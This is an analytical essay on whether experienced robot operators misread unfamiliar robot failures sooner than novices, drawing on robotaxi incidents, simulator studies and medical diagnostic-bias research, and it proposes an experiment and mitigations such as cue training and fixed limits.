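Engineers may replace a policy after an operator has learned how it fails, and the new policy may show different signs of failure. In the detector tests, Seligmann and colleagues ran two models on the same tasks with real robots. On a task with cups, the detector that measures disagreement between plans scored 0.97 for one model and 0.60 for the other, where 1 means that it caught every failure without a false alarm. Part of the gap may come from how often each model failed, which also affects the score. Even so, an operator who has learned to treat jerky movement as a warning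 may find it much less reliable after the policy is replaced.

Further training can also change what happens after a failure. The competition team found that after training on 50 tasks, their robot sometimes opened its gripper after a missed grasp without having been shown how. This was rare and barely raised the overall success rate. A simple software rule helped much more. It opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed in the training data, which roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks. An operator who had learned that the robot always needed her help after closing its gripper on air would now often be wrong.

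An update also changes how common each fault is. Suppose that 60 of every 100 stops are empty grasps and 40 have other causes, and that an update prevents 50 of the empty grasps. Empty grasps then account for 10 of the remaining 50 stops, so their share falls from 60% to 20%. An operator who still expects the old mix will think a stop is three times as likely to be an empty grasp as it is. Because the robot stops half as often, she also has fewer chances to notice the change.

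Engineers tend to work on the failures that keep coming back. *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that a policy can improve overall while still failing on certain objects in certain positions. Its training system records failed grasps and tries them again later. When a grasp keeps failing, a person picks up the object in virtual reality to show the system two points to grip. Once the robot's own hand has lifted the object by those points, the system trains the policy on them. If a company used a similar loop on working robots, the most persistent failures, which its operators would know best, would disappear first. This is an inference about operators, since the paper is about training a robot to grasp.

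Updates can create faults too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described one in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. Waymo's software already had a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. This version sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

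The old feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed. Someone who had watched the cars wait for school buses all spring would have had good reason to expect them to keep waiting. The first known case was on 22 September, and police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. There were no collisions. The filing describes a software release and does not mention retraining, but the difference hardly matters to an operator.

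Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a summary of the regulator's filing, most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix. The fix may still have made incidents rarer, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months and the period afterwards was much longer. But incidents continued, so an operator who read about the fix and stopped watching for the problem would have been mistaken.

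### Novices and experienced operators in a tunnel simulator

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with experienced operators as they supervised the same robot. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Each watched a simulated tracked vehicle explore four tunnel systems. The aim was to cover as much ground as possible in a limited time. If the robot seemed to be in trouble, the participant could place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to.

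The missions were recorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They could intervene once per mission, which ended the recording. The researchers later continued the simulation from each waypoint to see how much ground the robot would have covered. The robot got stuck in three missions, once in a narrow tunnel, once at a dead end, and once near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. In Scenario 3 it kept moving, but late in the mission it took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one.

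After the experiment, the researchers grouped people by their reported experience. The intermediate group knew something about robotics but had never used this simulator. The experienced group had used it for one to five years.

| | Novices | Intermediates | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Time of intervention | Earliest | Later | Later |
| Ground covered | No significant difference from the robot alone | More than novices or the robot alone | More than novices or the robot alone |
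| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.17 | 6.8 |
| People who rated their confidence | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The participants' comments help explain the timing. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot time to free itself, and one thought afterwards that waiting even longer would have helped. An intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, because it sometimes recovered in that time. That rule depends on how the current software behaves, and an update could make 20 seconds too long or too short.

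Experienced operators also placed better waypoints, which led the robot away from the trouble. In the narrow-tunnel mission, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the tunnel because they had not recognised the difficulty. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing operators misreading a scene, and they were the less experienced ones.

Novices were about as confident as experienced operators, although the novices' interventions did no better than leaving the robot alone. Intermediate operators were much less confident. Eight people gave no usable rating, so the averages are based on very few answers. Recalculating from the averages and standard deviations gives weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than Jiang and colleagues state, though the difference would still be statistically significant.

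In Scenario 3, only a few people noticed and corrected the robot's inefficient route, and the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. This fits the idea that people overlook a failure when the robot doesn't stop or shake. But the experiment's design probably exaggerates the effect. The wrong turn came near the end, and the recording ended once someone placed a waypoint, so anyone who had already placed one never saw the turn. Novices tended to step in early, so they would have been the least likely to see it.

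The statistics for timing and ground covered also call for caution. The published analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent pieces of information left for estimating chance variation). That equals the 108 results from 27 people with four missions each, minus the 12 combinations of group and mission, which suggests that the researchers treated one person's four results as if they came from four different people. Someone who is cautious in one tunnel is likely to be cautious in the next, so a comparison between groups should be based on the 27 people, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom.

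This could change the conclusion, because under the standard correction for repeated results, the difference in timing would stop being statistically significant if the correlation between one person's results exceeded about 0.2. Jiang and colleagues do not report that correlation. The result for ground covered is even more fragile, since its overall p-value was 0.036, compared with 0.006 for timing. With only five people in the experienced group, one unusually patient operator could also have shifted the group's average considerably.

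The researchers also did not measure whether people diagnosed the failures correctly or when they reached a diagnosis. They only asked people why they had intervened. An experienced operator could have committed to a diagnosis well before intervening, for example by deciding within two seconds that the robot was stuck and then waiting half a minute in case it got free. The later interventions therefore don't show whether experienced operators would misread new failures faster.

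The robot also differed from those in the previous examples in that it built a map with laser scans and planned routes across it, instead of using a vision-language-action model. Its failures were easy to see in three of the four missions, and none was a rare fault that resembled a common one.

Other studies of takeover used only experienced people, so they offer no comparison with less experienced ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that Robinson and colleagues' earlier study of search-and-rescue robots included only expert operators. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) used one experienced operator for every trial in which a person steered the robot. The operator had to tighten a bolt by remote control after the robot's powered bolt driver failed, and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the arm collided with itself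 and the operator did not realise, although the screen showed the arm's full posture.

As with the vibration gauge at Kegworth, nothing shows that experience caused the operator to miss it. In these trials the operator also knew beforehand what had failed, so there was nothing to diagnose. Taking manual control took 3 to 10 seconds, but Pagliara and colleagues timed only how long the operator took to engage the hand controls after the robot stopped. In another set of trials, they gave the robot a wrong position for the bolt and scripted the operator to miss the error at the checking stage, so those trials don't show how often operators would miss it.

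### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already employ people to help cars remotely, and at Tesla these operators can drive the car. Electrek (2026) found three crashes under remote control in Tesla's reports to the regulator. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because a car would not move forward. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator took over and drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash was in Houston.

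UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* relays a later count, which adds two collisions in August at about 1 mph or less. The descriptions cover what the cars did but not what the operators thought they were seeing. An operator could have driven into a fence after mistaking a curb for open road, but a delayed picture or clumsy steering could have caused the same crash. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate what share of takeovers end in a crash.

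At Waymo, remote staff mostly answer questions. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving on the road and that its software can accept or reject the staff's advice. One answer from remote staff is now part of a federal investigation, the clearest case so far of a remote assistant getting a scene wrong.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

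The Waymo software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The answer was wrong. The question had asked about the flashing lights and stop arms, which distinguish a bus that is loading children from one that is merely standing at the roadside. If the assistant took the bus for one that was merely standing there, this was misrecognition. The passing traffic may have encouraged that reading, since drivers normally stop for a bus that is loading children. But the assistant may also have clicked the wrong answer, which would be a slip, or the lights may have been hard to make out in the picture. The preliminary report does not cover what was on the assistant's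 screen, how long the answer took or how much experience the assistant had, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In the January incident, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove on too soon after a person in Michigan sent it an answer. Waymo had finished installing its fix for the recalled software two months earlier. But from the street the incident would have looked just like the ones behind the recall, and an engineer who knew the recall well could easily have blamed the old software fault. The evidence that set this case apart was in the log of messages between the car and the person in Michigan, which no video of the street would show.

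## Would experienced operators misread new robot failures faster than novices?

Experience can lead an operator to the wrong explanation, but it can also help her check that explanation. Someone who had never heard of the Waymo recall could not have blamed the January incident on the old fault, but she might not have known to look for a message log either. Whether experienced operators would misread new failures faster than novices depends on which effect is stronger, and none of the experiments described so far measured both in the same people.

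### Sooner, more often, or with more confidence

"Misread faster" could mean that experienced operators settle on a wrong explanation sooner than novices, that they do so in a larger share of cases, or that they are more confident in the wrong explanation. Each of these can be true without the others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 experienced operators and 100 novices watch the same new failure, which looks like a jam. Forty of the experienced operators take it for a jam, 30 of them within five seconds. Sixty of the novices blame a jam or some other wrong cause, but only ten of them within five seconds. At the five-second mark, three times as many experienced operators as novices have misread the failure. A minute later, more novices have misread it, 60 to 40. A company should therefore worry more about its experienced staff if its robots carry out a retry at once, but more about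 its new staff if the robots wait a minute for confirmation.

The average time each group takes to reach a wrong explanation would not show whether failures that look familiar mislead experienced operators in particular. Experienced operators may be quicker at everything, including reaching right answers, and if few of them go wrong, those few may be unusually hasty. It is safer to count how many people in each group have settled on a wrong explanation by a given moment, and to compare that with the same people's speed on ordinary failures.

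Confidence should be measured separately from accuracy because it can rise when accuracy does not. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, analysed answers from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot. After each video, participants chose a cause from a list and rated their confidence, then read the robot's explanation and did both again. One style of explanation described what the robot had done but left out the circumstances. When the battery was low, for example, the explanation was that the robot had set off, slowed to a stop and been unable to go on. These explanations made people significantly more confident than the control group, while their answers became slightly less accurate (a drop small enough to be chance). Confidence also differed little with experience in the tunnel simulator, where novices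 were about as sure of themselves as the experienced operators.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that experienced operators would misread new failures sooner runs as follows.

1. Experienced operators classify a failure by its likeness to failures they have seen.
2. Some failures of a new policy are look-alikes of familiar ones.
3. The operators' past cases come from other robots or from earlier policies.
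4. A strong likeness shortens commitment time by more than experience helps operators notice the mismatch.
5. Novices have no such pattern to match, so they commit later.

If all five are true, experienced operators will settle on wrong explanations of look-alike failures sooner than novices will. They won't necessarily be wrong more often, because a novice who takes longer may still end up with the wrong cause. The five also don't imply anything about how confident either group will be.

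Most of the evidence that people classify by likeness comes from fire officers, chess players and doctors. Robot operators in a hurry probably do the same, but only when the robot's behaviour reminds them of something. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022), a study of 16 search-and-rescue missions, reports that expert operators were several times unable to work out what the robots were trying to do. In those cases they had not matched the behaviour to any familiar case. An engineer with the logs and an hour to spare may not rely on likeness much either. Classifying by likeness is most plausible for someone who watches a dozen robots and has to answer within seconds.

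### Look-alike failures and out-of-date experience

Robot failures with different causes can look the same. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) gives the example of a robot that fails to grasp an object. The object may be out of reach or hidden, or the software may have misjudged which parts of the image belong to the object.

Das and colleagues simulated a kitchen robot that failed for six different reasons and asked 80 people recruited online to identify the causes from short animations. In the first round, which included no explanations, only ten people answered everything correctly. A program that the researchers trained to explain failures also had trouble distinguishing objects that were too far away from objects that were too close to others. But the robot followed a programmed sequence of steps, and none of the six causes was a rare event that looked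 like a common one.

Robots that run learned policies may fail in ways that experienced operators might misread. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video-generating model to predict how policies will behave. In one example, a policy told to put a pink brush in a bowl heads for a banana instead, which an operator could easily take for a mistake in the order.

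*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) describes 800 attempts at robot tasks, of which 63 failed. In 25 of the failures, the model declared the task complete too soon, and 23 of these came from a task that involved moving a cube to a target. When the robot has to push the cube instead of lifting it, the attempt counts as a success only if the gripper is open at the end. Most people would probably see a cube on its target as a success even if the gripper beside it were closed.

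The same work raises the most serious difficulty for this premise. Its labels describe what the robot visibly did, not what went wrong inside the model. If the people who ran the test do not know why the model stopped early, nobody can mark an operator's explanation of the cause as wrong. Many failures of learned policies may be like this. An operator can still misread what happened, for example by thinking that an empty gripper is holding a parcel.

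When engineers replace a robot's policy every few weeks, operators' experience clearly comes partly from other machines, and skill gained elsewhere can transfer badly. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen spent two weeks observing scientists in Pittsburgh who were using a rover in Chile (*Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2006). The scientists made errors in commanding the rover and interpreting its data, which the researchers attribute to distance and to differences between the scientists' training and the engineers'. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), by the same researchers, adds that the rover's level of autonomy affected how people reached an accurate understanding of what it was doing. An operator who moves from a robot she steers to one that steers itself may therefore need to learn a different way of keeping track of what it is doing. Neither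 report compares the scientists with people who knew less, so they can't show that the scientists' knowledge misled them.

Experience with one policy may also remain useful with another. *LIBERO-RECOVER* groups the failures of several policies into a few recurring patterns. In one, a policy continues its sequence of movements without checking whether the last one worked. An operator who has learned from one policy to look for an empty gripper would be wise to look for it with the next.

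### What novices bring with them

Novices also have patterns to match, because they know how people behave. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) argues that people understand unfamiliar things through what they already know. Someone who thinks of a robot as human-like will therefore explain its behaviour as she would a person's. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that people expected more human-like explanations from robots that looked more human. Its results suggest that people may unknowingly treat even the least human-looking robot as having a mind. A novice who sees a robot arm hovering over a bin might think that it is deciding what to do, or that it can't see the parcel because she couldn't see it from there.

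*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested whether people assume that a robot sees as they do. Participants watched videos of a humanoid robot facing a ball in one of two baskets. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball, and an eye tracker recorded which of its arms people looked at just before the robot moved. When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the original basket. They apparently assumed that the robot, like a person, could not see through cloth.

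With a transparent curtain, though, six of ten people expected the robot to have seen the ball move and four did not, which is no better than chance. So people did not simply treat the robot as a person. In both conditions, more than half of the 30 participants looked at neither arm in time, so their expectations are unknown. Thellman and Ziemke also tested hearing, but they interpret a glance towards the same arm in opposite ways in two places in their paper, so that result is hard to use.

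These were expectations about what a robot would do next, formed before it moved. Explaining a failure takes more thought, and a person may expect something without being ready to act on it. Still, the experiment shows that people who have never encountered a robot can already have definite and possibly wrong ideas about it.

The timing of novices' interventions doesn't show when they settle on an explanation for a failure. A novice can send the robot somewhere else because it has stopped near a wall, without any idea why it stopped. So although novices in the tunnel simulator intervened earlier than experienced operators, they could still have settled on an explanation later. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lewis and colleagues in which novices also issued stop commands more often than experts. Stopping the robot is sensible when one has no explanation, so acting sooner doesn't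 necessarily mean misreading the failure sooner.

The argument can still hold on the weaker premise that novices' analogies come to mind more slowly than an experienced operator's memory of a jam. This is plausible because a novice's analogy, such as "it can't see the parcel", matches a halted arm less specifically than an operator's memories of the last 300 halted arms do. None of these studies measured how quickly either comes to mind.

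### The weakest premise

The weakest of the five claims is that resemblance to a familiar failure speeds up people's judgment more than experience helps them notice a mismatch. Experience can help people think of a jam sooner, but it can also help them see sooner that the parcels lie apart.

Suppose a novice needs 10 seconds to think of a jam and 14 seconds to notice the gap between the parcels, while an experienced operator needs 2 and 4. The experienced operator misreads the failure first, but she corrects herself six seconds before the novice has any explanation. If the robot starts a retry as soon as she orders one, it may damage something before she corrects herself. A five-second delay would give her time to cancel the retry before it did any harm. But if hundreds of jams have taught her to stop looking at the gap, she still misreads the failure after 2 seconds and does not correct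 herself.

The best evidence for the premise comes from hospital doctors. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues tested 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, using a method much like that of the Dutch study of 62 residents. Four of eight new cases resembled ones the residents had just judged but had different diagnoses. The residents answered without stopping to analyse the cases. The table gives the average accuracy score, where 4 is perfect.

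| | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases resembling ones just seen | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| Other cases | 1.42 | 2.19 |

The second-year residents did better on the other cases and worse on the look-alikes. They gave one of the earlier diagnoses an average of 1.44 times when they had seen the similar case beforehand and 0.72 times when they had not. This is close to what should happen with robot operators if the argument is right, because the more experienced group lost its advantage on cases that resembled a recent one but had a different diagnosis.

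This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that, if the two groups were equally good at look-alikes, a gap as large as the one between 2.03 and 1.55 would turn up about 12% of the time. The gap on the other cases is less likely to be chance. It is also unclear why beginners did better on look-alikes than on the other cases. Judging a similar case may have taught them something about that group of diseases.

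The misleading cases came from the experiment itself, and the groups differed by only one year of training. The experiment mainly measured accuracy and how often residents repeated an earlier diagnosis, so the result is evidence about whether experienced people misread cases more often, not whether they misread them sooner.

AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* quotes researchers who suggest that physicians with many years of practice may be even more susceptible to such errors, because they probably rely more on quick recognition. However, everyone the researchers tested was still in training. The chess results suggest the opposite, since the strongest players were the least likely to miss the better move.

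Experience can also help people notice things. Police1 describes a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of recruits in their first weeks of training failed to notice a handgun, compared with 33% of veteran officers. This suggests that experience helps people notice dangers they have learned to look for, such as guns, but a robot operator may have no reason to look for a reading that has never mattered before.

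The claim that experienced operators generally misread new robot failures faster than novices is unproven and probably wrong. An operator who has learned on the job to tell a jam from an empty grasp should notice sooner than a novice when a new failure doesn't match a familiar one. The claim is much more plausible for an operator who has cleared thousands of jams and seen few other failures.

### The answer for different kinds of failure

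When a new robot failure looks like a familiar one, I expect experienced operators to settle on a wrong explanation sooner than novices, if only because they settle on most explanations sooner. Whether they are wrong more often probably depends on how varied their past cases were and whether they know which cue distinguishes the two failures. There is too little evidence to predict which group would be more confident.

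The prediction reverses when a failure is unlike anything the experienced operator knows. The novice then seems more likely to misread it, and to do so first. If an arm begins to draw slow circles above the bin, the experienced operator has seen enough stops to know that this is strange, and she is likely to hesitate or call someone, as the fire chiefs did at the pumping station. A novice can't tell an unprecedented failure from one that happens every week, because all of them are new to her. She may explain the circles as readily as she would explain a jam, perhaps by supposing that the arm is searching for something.

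An update is the worst case for the experienced operator, because she may not know that anything has changed. Suppose 600 of her first 1,000 stops were empty grasps, and an update then lowers their share from 60% to 20%. After another 50 stops, ten of them empty grasps, her overall tally is 610 in 1,050, or 58%. A colleague who started on the day of the update has seen ten in 50, the correct 20%. The experienced operator would need another 950 stops before her tally fell even to 40%. She could correct it immediately by counting only the stops since the update, but she would have to know when the update happened and think that it mattered.

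People may not weigh their past so mechanically. In another of Thellman and Ziemke's experiments, the robot repeatedly pointed to the right basket despite an opaque curtain, or to the wrong one despite a transparent curtain. People's first predictions were correct 26% of the time, but this rose to 64% after they had seen one answer and then stayed around 70%. If operators adjusted this quickly, an update would mislead them for only a few stops.

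I doubt they would. The participants were correcting an assumption about a robot they had just encountered, and they saw the robot's answer every time. An operator may order a retry, see the arm start moving again and never learn what stopped it.

### An experiment that could decide it

An experiment should test people with different levels of experience on each type of failure. Each person would watch recordings of familiar failures, new failures that resemble familiar ones, and failures unlike any they had seen, then another set recorded after an update.

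Real operators should take part, but they are not enough, because those who stay in the job for years may differ from those who leave, and Jiang and colleagues found that few are available. A second group of volunteers would therefore practise in a simulator. Each would be randomly assigned 500 stops that were nearly all jams, 500 stops of many kinds, or only 50 stops. If the volunteers who had seen almost nothing but jams misread look-alikes sooner than those with 50 stops, and those with varied practice did not, narrow experience would be the cause.

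Recordings give everyone the same evidence at the same moment. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed that researchers can collect suitable footage. They took real recordings of robots attempting 16 tasks from three published evaluations and recruited 112 people online to judge them. But they slowed the videos towards the end and let people rewind, which suited their questions about trust but would ruin a measure of how quickly people commit to a diagnosis. Their descriptions of the failures deliberately avoided guessing at the cause. In the experiment proposed here, engineers should create the faults themselves, for instance by changing the wrapping or nudging a camera, so that the correct diagnosis is known.

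Each new failure should look the same as a familiar one for the first few seconds, then show a cue that distinguishes them at a known time. Researchers should check this with two groups before the main experiment. The group that sees only the first few seconds should confuse the two, which would show that they are similar enough to mislead people. The group that learns about the cue beforehand should be able to tell them apart, which would show that people can detect the difference.

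The screen should show what an operator normally sees, including other robots and the force reading in its usual place. *Drivers' and non-drivers' performance in a change detection task* (2014) reviews conflicting evidence on whether driving experience helps people spot changes in pictures of road scenes. It suggests that drivers do better only when the task makes them spread their attention as they would on the road. A close-up of a single gripper could therefore hide experienced operators' skills. Most clips should also show normal work or familiar failures, since people would soon grow suspicious if every second clip showed an unfamiliar one.

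Participants could press one button to stop the robot without explaining why. This would separate people who want to halt a robot from people who think they know what is wrong with it. They would press a second button when they were ready to act on an explanation. The clip would then pause while they wrote the cause in their own words, or that they did not know, chose a response and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The clip would then continue, and they could change their answers at any time. Robb and colleagues asked people to choose from a list, but a list shows the right cause to people who might never have thought of it. Two people who did not know the participants' experience would sort the written answers into causes.

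The researchers should define novices by their past experience rather than their scores. Das and colleagues removed the ten people who got everything right in the opening round, assuming they were not novices. The same rule here would remove the best novices and make experience look more helpful than it is.

If each person saw one look-alike, each group would need about 97 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% in the share who misread it. If each person saw six, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, about 33 people per group would be enough. That is still more than six times the number of experienced operators in the tunnel study.

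| Claim about experienced operators and look-alikes | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| They misread them sooner | More of them than novices have named a wrong cause by five seconds, by a wider margin than their general speed explains | They slow down on look-alikes compared with the familiar twins, or novices are wrong just as soon |
| They misread them more often | More of them name a wrong cause before the clip ends | Fewer do, or novices make as many errors by naming other causes |
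| They are more confident when wrong | They rate wrong answers higher and revise them less once the cue appears | They are less sure about look-alikes than about the twins, or revise as readily as novices |

The analysis needs to account for experienced operators' general speed. If they take half as long as novices on every type of failure and make the same share of errors, their wrong answers will also come in half the time. The first row would then count against the claim that a new failure's resemblance to familiar ones makes them answer faster, even though they gave wrong answers sooner than novices did.

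The causes that participants write down would test whether novices explain robot failures by analogy with human behaviour. If they do, novices should write more often than experienced operators that the robot could not see something or was unsure what to do, while experienced operators should more often name a jam. The two groups could then need different training even if they were wrong equally often.

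In the last part, the policy would change while the screen stayed the same, and the researchers would tell half of each group about the change. Telling them might not help. Thellman and Ziemke told some people what their robot could and could not perceive, and those people's predictions were correct 63% of the time, compared with 44% for people who were told nothing, but the difference could have been due to chance. If people with long practice on the old policy misread the first few new failures and then caught up with the novices, the danger would be brief. If they still named the old fault after 20 stops, despite seeing the true cause each time, that would be the strongest evidence that experience itself was holding them back.

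## Ways to interrupt a wrong first reading

Companies have to train robot operators now, before anyone has run such an experiment. They can teach operators about look-alike failures in advance, get them to question a first reading as they form it, or set fixed limits on what they can do once they have settled on it. Most trials of training and questioning come from medicine, and most experience with fixed limits comes from aviation.

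### Learning the look-alikes beforehand

Emergency physicians often have to tell an epileptic seizure from a faint or from a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. In *Teaching distinguishing semiological features improves diagnostic accuracy of seizure-like events*, Grönheit, Behrens and colleagues (2022) tested whether a 45-minute lesson could help 40 emergency physicians do this. The lesson used recordings of patients to point out distinguishing cues, such as the tendency of psychogenic seizures to last a long time and fluctuate. The physicians diagnosed five videos before the lesson and five different ones afterwards, and correct diagnoses rose from 45% to 79%.

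Before the lesson, the physicians recognised 88% of the seizures with whole-body convulsions, the kind most people associate with epilepsy, but only 30% of the psychogenic seizures and 15% of the faints. Afterwards they recognised 88% of the psychogenic seizures but still only 35% of the faints. Physicians who had treated more seizures or had been qualified for longer did no better before or after the lesson. Experience had apparently not taught them the cues that a short lesson could, perhaps because emergency physicians hand patients over and may never hear the final diagnosis. A robot operator who clears a stop and turns to the next robot may likewise never learn what caused it.

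The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Only eight physicians took a third test at least six months later, and they did worse than just after the lesson but better than before it. A randomised experiment gives firmer support. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) report that residents who had studied the relevant cues a week earlier scored 0.40 on look-alike cases, against 0.24 for those who had studied other diseases. That experiment first had to plant a misleading diagnosis in the residents' minds. According to *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, another team tried to do this with different cases and largely failed, so the benefit may be smaller when the wrong diagnosis is less tempting.

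A company could copy the lesson by showing operators clips of a jam and an empty grasp side by side, with the force reading visible in both. The company would need new clips after each update that changed how the robot fails.

### Asking what should happen next

A first reading implies predictions, which an operator can state and then check. For example, if an arm has jammed, the force sensor should show resistance from the parcel.

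Berman and Dismukes similarly recommend that pilots say aloud what the threat is, what signs of it they can observe and how they plan to deal with it. The pilots should then ask what would happen if their assumptions were wrong, how they would know, and whether they would know in time. The crew approaching Little Rock might have said that the storm was still northwest of the airport and that gusts or a shift in the wind would mean it had arrived. The controller's first report of either would then have been a reason to leave. Timing matters because some cues come too late. For example, an operator who would learn that there was no jam only when the gripper hit the bin needs an earlier cue.

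Berman and Dismukes based this advice on accidents and did not test it. They warn that crews have to ask the questions early, because an overloaded crew stops thinking ahead and tends to drop its checks first.

Doctors have tested a longer version called deliberate reflection. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor reads the case and gives a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are missing. She does the same for some alternatives before choosing. Looking for missing findings could have helped the students and trainees who overlooked the absent click of a heart valve, but not those who had learned the wrong meaning for it.

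Deliberate reflection has had mixed results. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection made students more accurate at identifying skin lesions, but their confidence matched their accuracy no better than before. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes work in which reflection improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but made medical students' diagnoses worse.

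Lambe, Hevey and Kelly had reviewed earlier trials and found guided reflection the most consistently successful method. They then tested it on 186 medical students, and it did not help (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, 2018). Some students gave their first impression of four cases, while others worked through the reflection steps and tried to think of either two or six alternative diagnoses. Those who reflected changed 70 diagnoses, correcting 30 and replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one 40 times.

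The students who reflected listed the correct diagnosis in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 41%. An operator who lists "jam", "heavy parcel" and "empty grasp" has the same difficulty choosing the right one unless she knows which reading distinguishes them.

### Slowing down and listing causes

Haste may not be the main cause of wrong diagnoses, so telling doctors to take their time may do little to prevent them. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 cases to 204 second-year residents. They told those tested in 2010 to be as quick as they could without making mistakes, and those tested in 2011 to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case, compared with 69 for the quick group, but was no more accurate. The groups came from different years, so they may have differed in ability, but a large benefit from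 taking more time would probably still have shown. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than correct ones.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a more specific reminder in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. After each of ten cases designed to mislead, doctors received a checklist called SLOW, which prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. In separate interviews, doctors said they liked the checklist and thought it helped. But it did not improve the answers of doctors in the trial, who took no longer over the cases than the control group, so some may have clicked through it.

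About three-quarters of those who began the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 people where the researchers had wanted 168. Even so, the result is evidence against a large benefit. The confidence interval runs from about one fewer correct answer per ten cases to about half an answer more, which excludes the gain of one per ten that the researchers had hoped for.

A list of possible causes is more concrete than a reminder. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, asked 90 medical students to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. Another group did the same with a list of 17 causes, which included the correct one for only half the patients. The researchers had warned this group that the correct cause might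 be missing.

| What people were given | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be careful (Norman and colleagues) | 44.5% | 45.0% |
| SLOW checklist (O’Sullivan and Schofield) | 31% | 28% |
| Reflection with two alternatives (Lambe and colleagues) | 47% | 42% |
| Reflection with six alternatives (Lambe and colleagues) | 47% | 41% |
| Instruction to write down alternatives (Kämmer and colleagues) | 49% | 53% |
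| List that included the right cause (Kämmer and colleagues) | 49% | 75% |
| List that left out the right cause (Kämmer and colleagues) | 49% | 43% |

Only the list with the right cause made a statistically reliable difference. But students given a list were about ten points more confident, on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not it included the right cause. Students with an incomplete list took 4 minutes 20 seconds per patient, compared with 2 minutes 59 seconds for those with no list. A card of known faults beside an operator's screen would therefore help with those faults, but it could slow the operator down and make her more confident in a wrong answer when the failure is one nobody has seen.

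### Limits that need no diagnosis

A fixed limit can work even when nobody has thought of the cause. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* describes airlines' approach limits as a series of "gates", at which a crew outside the limits must break off the approach. A captain who is 50 knots too fast at a gate does not have to know whether the cause is a tailwind, a late clearance or her own mistake.

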